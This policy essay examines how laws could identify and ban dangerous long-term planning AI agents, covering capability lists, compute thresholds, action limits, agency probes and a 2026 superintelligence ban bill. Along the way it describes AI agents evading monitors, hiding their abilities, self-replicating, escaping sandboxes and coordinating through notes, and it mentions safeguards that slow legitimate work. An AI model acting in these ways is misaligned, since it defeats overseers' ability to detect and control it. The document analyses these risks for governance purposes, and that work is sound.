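The usual measure of long-horizon planning is METR's time horizon, which had reached 27 hours by November 2026. It captures only part of the capability Shevlane and colleagues describe. Their model adapts its plans to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, including in settings it has never seen, whereas METR's standard tasks are self-contained. OpenAI's research category of long-range autonomy is closer to Cohen's concern. It refers to carrying out something like a major cyberattack from start to finish without human direction, tricking people if necessary.

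The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did some of this, but they worked as a group of hundreds, and their only goal was the score on one test.

Deception involves two abilities, fooling people and evading monitoring. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes tests of whether the models could deceive human volunteers in one-to-one conversations. The companies' current thresholds are mostly about monitoring. A model in OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra's partial control over its written reasoning falls short of this, because changing the reasoning on request isn't the same as fooling a monitor.

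Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may notice tests more often than the company thinks. These doubts are hard to resolve with more tests of the same kind, because a model that is good enough at deception can hide how good it is. Reassuring test results are therefore less informative about deception than about any other capability on the list.

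The evidence is thinnest for self-replication. Shevlane and colleagues broke it down into steps such as escaping from the local environment, avoiding monitoring, earning money, renting computers with it and copying the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). In 2023 Google gave agents built on Gemini difficult tasks in acquiring resources and improving themselves, and they weren't close to succeeding at most of them. The July agents escaped and ran code on another company's machines. Surviving there is a separate skill, and in May 2026 METR thought agents were still far from having it. Agents have improved quickly since then, so METR needs to check again.

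### Abilities that are also useful

The two previously unknown flaws that Astra found went to the software's maintainers to fix. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the next step is to repair it or exploit it. As a compromise, OpenAI gives a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first and extends it to more defenders later, while the version for everyone else refuses more requests. The company warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

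A company that wants an agent to run its purchasing for ten years wants the same ability that makes a long-term planning agent dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues left many generally useful abilities off their list, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although they thought these could be relevant to extreme risks. They kept planning on it even though planning is nearly as general. A law that banned every listed ability would therefore ban much of what people pay for. For an ability like planning, the law has to specify what level counts as dangerous, or count it only in combination with other abilities.

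### Abilities that are dangerous only together

OpenAI's example of such a combination is a model that has High cyber capability and can also pursue a long plan by itself. High cyber capability alone is mainly a risk in the hands of criminals, but a model with both might break through OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk on the list. Any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category and also shows long-range autonomy therefore needs a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

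Rules for combinations of capabilities are hard to write. Suppose an agent needs both hacking skill and the ability to plan to escape. A law that applies to any system with either ability will cover a program that only scans for software flaws, while a law that requires both will miss a skilled planner that can pay a hacker. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model can get a missing ability from its user, hired workers or another AI system.

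A model can also get a capability from copies of itself, as the July agents did when they shared their discoveries. Testing those agents one at a time would have underestimated them, yet all the lists above describe what a single model can do.

### Thresholds without numbers

A model meets Google's cyber threshold when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google doesn't put a figure on "severe". The 2023 order left "high levels of performance" and "serious risk" just as open. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, unprompted, that such definitions were too vague. The researchers warn that vagueness may lead companies afraid of penalties to report everything and swamp the officials who read the reports, while others may keep quiet because they aren't sure the law protects what they disclose.

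Some lists put numbers on the harm, but the numbers differ widely. In its internal framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its framework for regulators, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Neither framework includes a pass mark for tests. To convert "could contribute to 50 deaths" into "solves 60% of these tasks", somebody has to estimate who would use the model, for what, and how often they would succeed.

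Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and that third parties eventually judge whether the argument is good enough. This is honest and probably unavoidable, but it means that how strict the rule is depends on how strict those third parties are.

### Lists of harms that leave out loss of control

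Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was "not about loss of control of AI at all, really". It dealt with mass casualties and damage of half a billion dollars. His point is also about timing. An agent that has escaped its developer's control and is waiting for a better opportunity has not yet killed anyone or cost anyone money. A law that covers only such harm would not apply until the agent acted, which may be too late.

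More recent texts include loss of control, but often in a weaker form. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 US Senate bill that counts loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as hiding true capabilities, among "adverse AI incidents". But an incident has already happened, while Cohen wants to know what an agent could do before anyone builds it. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe abilities, but the company calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

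OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the company's rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Those measures target people who use a model to manipulate others, but they don't address an agent that persuades an employee to help it escape, which may be easier than breaking out of a sandbox.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to what Cohen asks for, but it depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies when people rely heavily on a system, give it access to sensitive assets, and can't dismiss the possibility that it could commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The system needs only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence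 how they train its successors or interfere with the evidence about its own safety. The same model could cross the threshold there but fall well below it when used only for chat. A list of model capabilities can't capture this difference, so a law aimed at loss of control would also need to cover what the system can access.

### Why an incomplete list can still work as a trigger

A list meant to trigger precautions doesn't have to describe every route to catastrophe. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can agree on such a policy, because its strict requirements apply soon if progress is rapid and hardly affect anyone if it stalls. Hadfield and Russell, who co-wrote the *Science* proposal with Cohen,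 also co-wrote this paper.

Gaps in the list matter less if dangerous abilities tend to occur together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent able to escape has all five listed abilities, and that each test has an independent 60% chance of detecting the ability it looks for. At least one test will then detect an ability in 99% of cases. If legislators forgot to list two of the abilities, the other three tests would still do so in about 94%.

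The argument depends on the tests failing independently. If the agent hides its abilities, or if the testers use poor tools throughout, the tests will tend to fail together, and in the worst case five tests are no better than one. A cautious rule for interpreting the results protects against this more than a longer list does. Because tests can't reliably rule an ability out, Bengio and colleagues recommend large safety margins. One way to build in a margin is to act as soon as the developer can no longer show that a model is *below* the threshold.

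In August 2026, OpenAI took precautions before it had proof that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. On September 1, after more than three weeks of further tests, it concluded that Astra was at that level. OpenAI took these precautions even though the threshold was imprecise and its list had no proper entry for autonomy.

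Governments can restrict access to an AI system because of what it can do. According to Rep. Lieu, the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because their hacking abilities were so advanced (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

These episodes don't show that a trigger will hold when following it becomes expensive. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it could end the halt itself, and it released Astra later in September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before the next level. In February 2026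 Anthropic replaced this with plans of its own and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument against relying on voluntary triggers, but it applies much less to a list that binds every developer.

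## How could a law identify dangerous agents before they are built?

A ban on building a system has to apply before the system exists, but a list of capabilities describes what a finished system can do. For example, part of the ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. Nobody can observe what a system exhibits until a developer has built it, which is what the law was supposed to prevent.

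Identifying dangerous agents before they are built matters because people often couldn't undo the mistake of building one, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a developer who deletes a dangerous model can't prove that no copy survives. Enforcement also gets harder once a model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so inspectors looking for a forbidden model in use may have to find a single cabinet of hardware rather than a large data centre.

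### The "enough resources" test

Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a system by the resources used to build it. Their *Science* article, as quoted by Osogami, defines systems as dangerously capable if they are "trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Regulators would estimate the minimum resources needed to produce the listed capabilities and ban any long-term planning agent built with at least that amount. As Osogami notes, the article doesn't specify how much is enough, and training compute is the only concrete measure it suggests.

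The word "potentially" makes the test cautious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts see a 1% chance that 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to produce an agent that could escape human control, a 10% chance for 10²⁶ and a 50% chance for 10²⁷. Cohen would apply the ban wherever regulators can't rule out the danger, which puts the line at 10²⁵ or lower. The law would therefore forbid an agent trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, even though it would have a 99% chance of being too weak to escape. Setting the line at 10²⁷ would allow many harmless agents, but the first developer to approach it would face a nearly 50% chance of producing an agent that could escape.

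The test would cover several kinds of harmless system. Some would be agents that were trained badly, even though their developers spent enough to produce something dangerous. Others would be specialists, such as an agent trained in a simulator containing only a power grid to schedule the grid's maintenance over 30 years. This agent would meet the definition of a long-term planning agent, but it might never learn that people exist, let alone that they can switch it off. The test would also cover any capable agent whose goals happened to be good.

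Cohen defends the rule on the grounds that nobody can yet tell these cases apart in advance, and says regulators should relax it as research allows. This argument is strongest for systems near the top of the range, where permitting a dangerous agent could do permanent harm, while forbidding a safe one would only delay some benefits. It weakens as the threshold is lowered, because the rule then forbids more projects, and each is less likely to be dangerous.

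### Where the compute lines are

By the rule of thumb from the first section, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That puts this 2024 model between the two figures that legislators have used most.

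| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | 3.6 times the line |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Bill, September 2026 | 3.6 times the line |
| President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Revoked | 36% of the line |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Vetoed | 36% of the line |
| S. 2938, US Senate | 10²⁶ | Bill, 2025 | 36% of the line |

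The consequences of crossing a compute threshold vary widely. Under the EU's Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must meet extra requirements such as documentation. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above the threshold until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. An arbitrary threshold does much more damage when it halts development than when it requires paperwork. Osogami calls both thresholds arbitrary and without scientific grounding, but adds that nobody currently has a better way to evaluate existential risks than training compute.

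The main advantage of compute is that several parties can check it before or during training without having to understand the model. The developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and the company that owns the data centre knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end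 of 2028. Officials therefore face pressure to raise the threshold, even though better training methods are a reason to lower it.

### How fast a line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that took C FLOP will take C/gᵗ after t years. If g is 3, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, after two years. An agent just over the higher line in the table could by then be built with compute just over the lower one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same rate in terms of hardware: a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

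Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that it halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies on that estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single ability scale and finds a fall of about sixfold a year. For only the models with the most efficient methods, it finds about ninefold, with estimates from 3 to 40. In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

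| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10²⁶ FLOP takes, after one year | After two years | Time until it takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (models of 2012–2023) | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold (the worked example) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
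| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Ho considers the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks go out of date before anyone can follow a trend for long. One of Ho's own papers wrongly assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time, which could have made its estimated rate up to nine times too high. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning happens, and this pushes them too low.

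Past rates may also not continue. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, which all leading language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. According to Ho, switching to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gains that don't depend on scale at about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 9% a year. If those were the only gains, the compute needed for an ability would take 25 years to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵.

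Abilities have kept improving in periods when training compute barely grew, so something else is clearly contributing. Ho mainly suspects better data, including text that a stronger model has written. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The 9% figure excludes gains from better data and distillation, so it is far too low for a regulator to plan on, and a rate of several-fold a year is the safer assumption.

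*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more compute, while better methods mostly let smaller models match existing abilities. The compute needed for modest abilities fell by factors of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. The compute that different developers needed for the same ability also varied by as much as 61-fold. A compute threshold is therefore fairly good at catching the first agent with a new ability, which will probably come from one of the world's largest training runs, but poor at catching agents with the same ability that other developers can build with less compute two or three years later.

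A threshold that officials review once a year has to stay safe until the next review, so it should be set below the estimated danger point by as much as that point is expected to fall in a year. That means ten times lower on Ho's best guess, and 50 times lower at the top of Ho's range. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the new department's secretary adjust its threshold annually. S. 2938 also allows a new definition, but Congress Docket, a site that tracks bills, reports that this would take a rule from the Secretary of Energy and the approval of Congress. If that took two years and the danger point fell sixfold each year, a threshold initially set at that point would end up 36 times too high.

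### Abilities that come from running the model

A developer can also make a model more capable without more training by letting it work longer on each task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. The numbers are hypothetical, but the effect is real. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more work into the later training of a smaller model. It also reports that on some benchmarks, training models to reason before answering brought as big an improvement as the Transformer did.

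None of the EU, US and UK thresholds that Ansari examined accounts for inference compute. Running a model for longer is also getting cheaper, since the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

Osogami gives four reasons why adding a second limit, on inference compute, wouldn't work well. First, researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. Second, several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another, and the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut rises with the number of copies. Third, an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it isn't clear where a run begins and ends. Fourth, an agent that keeps learning can come to do with almost no computation what once took a long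 chain of reasoning. An inference limit also comes too late for a ban on building, because inference begins only after somebody has built the model. Barnett is somewhat less worried, because dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters that governments would be monitoring anyway.

Developers can also stay under a training-compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing model, three methods that Ansari cites from earlier work. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A law could close part of this gap by counting all the computation behind a model, including that of any model it started from or learned from, but this would depend on honest records from everyone in the chain. Ansari concludes that compute is useful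 for a first screening but insufficient alone, which seems right.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes limiting the number of actions an agent can take before a person steps in, regardless of how developers build it. An action might be a web search, a finished document or a command to another program. An agent could take up to T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that *every* sequence of T − 1 actions carries a very low existential risk.

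The formal argument starts from an unknown measure of danger, g. A sequence z is acceptable if g(z) is zero or less. Osogami assumes that danger can't rise faster than the distance d between one sequence and another:

g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀).

Suppose experience shows that z₀ is safe by a margin ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε. Anything within distance ε of z₀ then has a g value of at most −ε + ε = 0, so it is also acceptable. If distance is the difference in length and ε is 1, a good record with sequences of up to 1,000 actions justifies allowing 1,001. If those also prove very safe, the limit can rise to 1,002.

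The argument for compute thresholds has the same form. A regulator who considers all models up to 10²⁴ FLOP very safe, and measures distance in powers of ten, can accept models up to 10²⁵. Osogami prefers to measure actions because they are what affects the world, and because a developer can greatly change an agent's reasoning ability without changing its training compute. Earlier methods for limiting an AI system's impact also required knowing the state of the world, which is harder to observe than actions.

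The step from T − 1 to T depends on two assumptions: that no single action is catastrophic under normal circumstances, and that circumstances are still normal after T − 1 actions. Osogami accepts that the first assumption fails if an agent can launch a nuclear weapon, and would forbid such actions. But it also fails for coding agents, which can write and run a program as one action, and that program can do almost anything. GPT-6 Astra's escape from a hardened browser required the browser to open only one file. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check individually. That rule would remove most coding agents from the market, whatever the value of T.

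The assumption about T − 1 actions is even harder to support. By the formula in the section on testing, a regulator would need about three million runs without a disaster to have 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in one, and it would need that many at every new length. Even three million clean runs would reveal little about an agent that is waiting, like the 1,000-step agent in the earlier example, because the agent chooses when its danger jumps. The assumption about g excludes such jumps.

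The limit is still useful if the evidence is weak. An agent that must stop after 50 actions can't carry out a plan that takes 5,000, provided nothing carries over to the next run. OpenAI's agents broke that condition in July 2026 when they left notes and assignments for one another. Osogami extends the rule to groups by counting all the actions in a graph that records which agent passed work to which, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

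A regulator would decide whether to allow deployment from three documents: a list of the agent's permitted actions, the limit on the number of actions in a sequence with an explanation of how the developer counts them, and the safety evidence for shorter sequences. Anyone with access to the logs could check the count. However, the developer proposes the definition of an action, and could bundle a hundred steps into a single command to stay under the limit. A company could also employ someone to approve whatever the agent suggests. Michael Osborne, who gave evidence beside Cohen to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2023, warned of a "human dummy rubber-stamping decisions" as a way around AI law. The rule would also block a program that adjusts the heating in a greenhouse every minute for years, unless its developer had years of evidence to submit.

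Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy. A regulator can't use the proposal to decide which agents should not be built, because it applies to an agent that already exists and may already be worth stealing.

### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want the law to target a system's degree of agency, separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how far, when it meets obstacles, it changes its approach to keep pursuing a goal.

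Boddy and Joseph's method relies on probes of a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers trained probes to find what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status, then changed the chatbot's behaviour by adjusting those internal patterns. Boddy and Joseph would measure and adjust agency in the same way, using three "sliders", each set between −1 and 1. For each slider, a probe trained on multi-step tasks provides a direction v in the model's internal activity h. The software replaces h with h + αv, adjusting α until a second probe gives the intended reading.

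With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive industries and forbid further development above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher readings. These uses all assume that the probes work. Boddy and Joseph, who proposed them, have not shown this and say the approach needs empirical validation.

The measure is attractive because it can pick up dangerous agents that don't plan far ahead. The agents in the July break-in may not have been long-term planners, but they kept going without consulting anyone, so they would presumably have scored high on two of the three scales. However, none of the scales measures how far ahead a system plans. A system with a twenty-year goal could defer to its operators on every small matter, score low on independence and persistence, and still be the patient agent that worries Cohen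 most.

In practice, only the developer or an inspector the developer admits can take the readings, because they require access to the model's internals. A developer could train the model until the probes read low without changing what it does, or turn the sliders back up after the inspection. It could also move the agency into ordinary scaffold software, which can restart a model each time it stops without finishing and prompt it to try another way. A probe inside the model might never detect that persistence. The law would also wrongly catch some dependable systems, since Boddy and Joseph themselves recommend high persistence for agents that help run critical infrastructure.

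A probe can only measure a model that already exists. The earliest it could help is during training, by taking readings at intervals and stopping the run when they approach the ceiling. This would come before any test of a finished product, but a law would still have to specify which training runs need such readings.

### Naming the training method

Cohen told the committee in 2023 that rules that depend on inspecting a model's reasoning are less likely to succeed than rules about the algorithm that produced the model. He thought "AI" was the wrong concept for a law, because nobody agrees on what it covers, and proposed regulating "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". Systems that only predict, including those that imitate people, would remain unregulated. By 2024 he had added the resource test, so the ban would cover algorithms that can produce arbitrarily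 competent plans and are run with enough compute that nobody could rule out escape.

This is the only one of the three criteria that a regulator can apply before training starts. The training code already specifies whether there is a reward, what earns it, how long an episode lasts and how much weight later rewards get. A FLOP count can't distinguish the grid-maintenance agent from a chatbot of the same size, but an auditor who reads the code can see that the agent maximises its total reward over 30 years.

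The auditor also has to confirm that the developer ran the code it submitted. Counting chips can't confirm this, because the same chips can do either kind of training. Barnett hopes that hardware monitoring will one day distinguish training from inference without being too intrusive, but telling one kind of training from another requires a finer distinction.

A law that covered every system trained with reinforcement learning would catch far too much, because developers use it on nearly every chatbot. The law therefore also has to set a minimum horizon, in hours or years, which the definition of a long-term planning agent leaves open. A limit of one day would exempt a model rewarded for single answers but cover one trained on jobs that last a week. Any such figure would be as arbitrary as the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and there is less experience to base it on. The phrase "learned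 model of the world" could make the law cover too little. A language model has learned a great deal about the world but has no separate component with that name, so a developer's lawyers could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

The exemption for imitators is the easiest part of the law to abuse. A developer could train a planner by reinforcement learning in a country that allows it, record what the planner does, and train a second model to imitate the recordings. The second model would behave like the planner even though its own training involved no reward. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the exemption to models that imitate *people*, but a developer who collects text from the internet can't easily show that people wrote all of it. A developer could also abuse the exemption more subtly by having a model attempt each task a thousand times and training it to imitate the most successful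 attempts. Selecting those attempts has the same effect as a reward, even though no reward appears in the training code.

A developer could also add planning after training a model. Osogami describes agents in which separate search software explores many sequences of actions and uses a language model to suggest or judge each step. A model that only imitates could become part of a long-term planner this way without further training. Cohen's definition would cover the combined system, since somebody designed it to rank plans, but a rule that regulated only training runs would not.

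Cohen's proposal applies only when a system is a long-term planning agent *and* has enough resources. Requiring both keeps ordinary chatbots and small experiments legal, but it also lets a developer avoid the rules by not meeting one of the conditions. One way to limit this is to use a fairly low compute threshold only to decide which developers must submit their training plans. Officials would then decide whether a run could go ahead based on the reward, the horizon and the intended later stages. A threshold set too low would mostly mean extra paperwork for harmless developers, so officials could set it well below the point where they expect danger.

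## What would a ban contain?

Officials who review training plans need criteria for refusing them. Under the 2024 proposal, they would refuse plans that use a certain kind of algorithm. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026 bases its criteria mostly on what a system can do and how much computation went into it.

### The 2024 proposal

Cohen and colleagues propose banning the building of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, controlling resources, and requiring developers to report. Regulators would relax the ban once scientists can show that such agents are safe.

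Building the agent is itself the offence, so a company that trained one and never deployed it would still have broken the law. The article singles out agents that plan "far more effectively than humans" as a risk, which suggests that "sufficiently capable" means well above the level of a good human project manager. In practice the threshold would be lower, because regulators would ask what an agent with a given set of resources might be able to do.

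Controls on resources are meant to stop people who would ignore a ban. The relevant resources include trained models as well as chips. The proposal allows a model that imitates people, even if its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so anyone with a copy might turn it into a planner with under 10²⁴ FLOP more. Controlling only chips would leave developers free to publish such a model, which would give anyone who downloaded it most of what a banned agent requires. The exemption for imitators therefore needs limits on what developers may do with them.

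To apply the definition, an official would need to know what the developer rewards, over what period, and which existing models the project starts from. A count of chips can't provide this information, so developers would have to report it.

Relaxing the ban would be difficult. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests can expose a dangerous agent, and their rule would prevent anyone from building one to study. The evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, and Cohen distrusts extrapolation from weaker systems. The remaining options are mathematical guarantees or designs that violate one of the six assumptions in Cohen's argument, such as his pessimistic agent. Regulators would then probably exempt one design at a time instead of lifting the whole ban at once.

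### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23, 2026, that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, ban systems that show certain warning signs, and temporarily pause all development above a compute threshold. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), and both versions are still in committee.

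The sponsors announced the bill on September 3 and changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it. The table compares the summary Sanders and Casar first published with their later press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces.

| | September 3 | September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
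| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that fall just short | Covered if somebody can easily modify them to reach that level | No mention |
| Power over people | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

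A system has to meet only one of the two tests, ability or power. Under the September 3 wording, a system about as good as a competent office worker at a wide range of tasks would have counted as superintelligence. The later wording requires a system to be better than people at more than half of what they do.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the bill's test of power covers a system able to *plan and carry out* the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The press release omits *plan and carry out*, which could mislead readers. Without those words, the test might also cover a program that only designs viruses, even though it does nothing unless a person acts on its output.

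The ban on warning signs reaches much further. The bill calls these signs "precursor" characteristics, meaning anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason also mentions hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds evading shutdown commands.

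This list is longer than the one in the September 3 summary, which included neither weapons nor AI research. In the summary, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The agency still has that task in the September 23 press release, but the bill also forbids anyone to possess a system with one of the listed capabilities. The two provisions are compatible only if a developer gets some time to remove the capability before possession becomes a crime.

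Long-horizon planning is not among the traits listed in these accounts. The bill addresses it only by covering systems that could plan humanity's disempowerment.

#### The pause and what follows it

The pause covers "advanced" systems, which according to Stan are those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill with a threshold of 10²⁶, defines what counts more precisely, as "integer or floating-point operations". A law that counted only floating-point operations would let a developer lower its total by doing some of the arithmetic with integers.

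The pause has no fixed end date. HK01 reports that the president would appoint the department's secretary. A president could prolong the pause indefinitely by never filling the post, or end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and approving lenient rules. The pause also covers modifying and fine-tuning, so a company could not retrain an existing model to fix a safety flaw unless the bill makes an exception.

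Sanders and Casar present the pause as a way to make companies keep their promises. The September 3 announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards. But those promises depended on what a model could do and how well its developer could contain it. The bill would stop every project above 10²⁵ operations, including ones that no company would have paused under its own policy.

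After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, Roll Call reports. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. A board of scientific experts would advise the department.

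As Landes notes, Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban on superintelligence, so the department could not approve a superintelligent system even if every scientist on its board thought the system safe.

#### Penalties and foreign policy

The sponsors call the harshest penalty for a company the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected to a violation.

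The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unconnected with any company, who break the law recklessly. HK01 reports that employees who don't make the decisions would instead be banned from the industry for ten years, which might be enough to make engineers ask what a training run is for.

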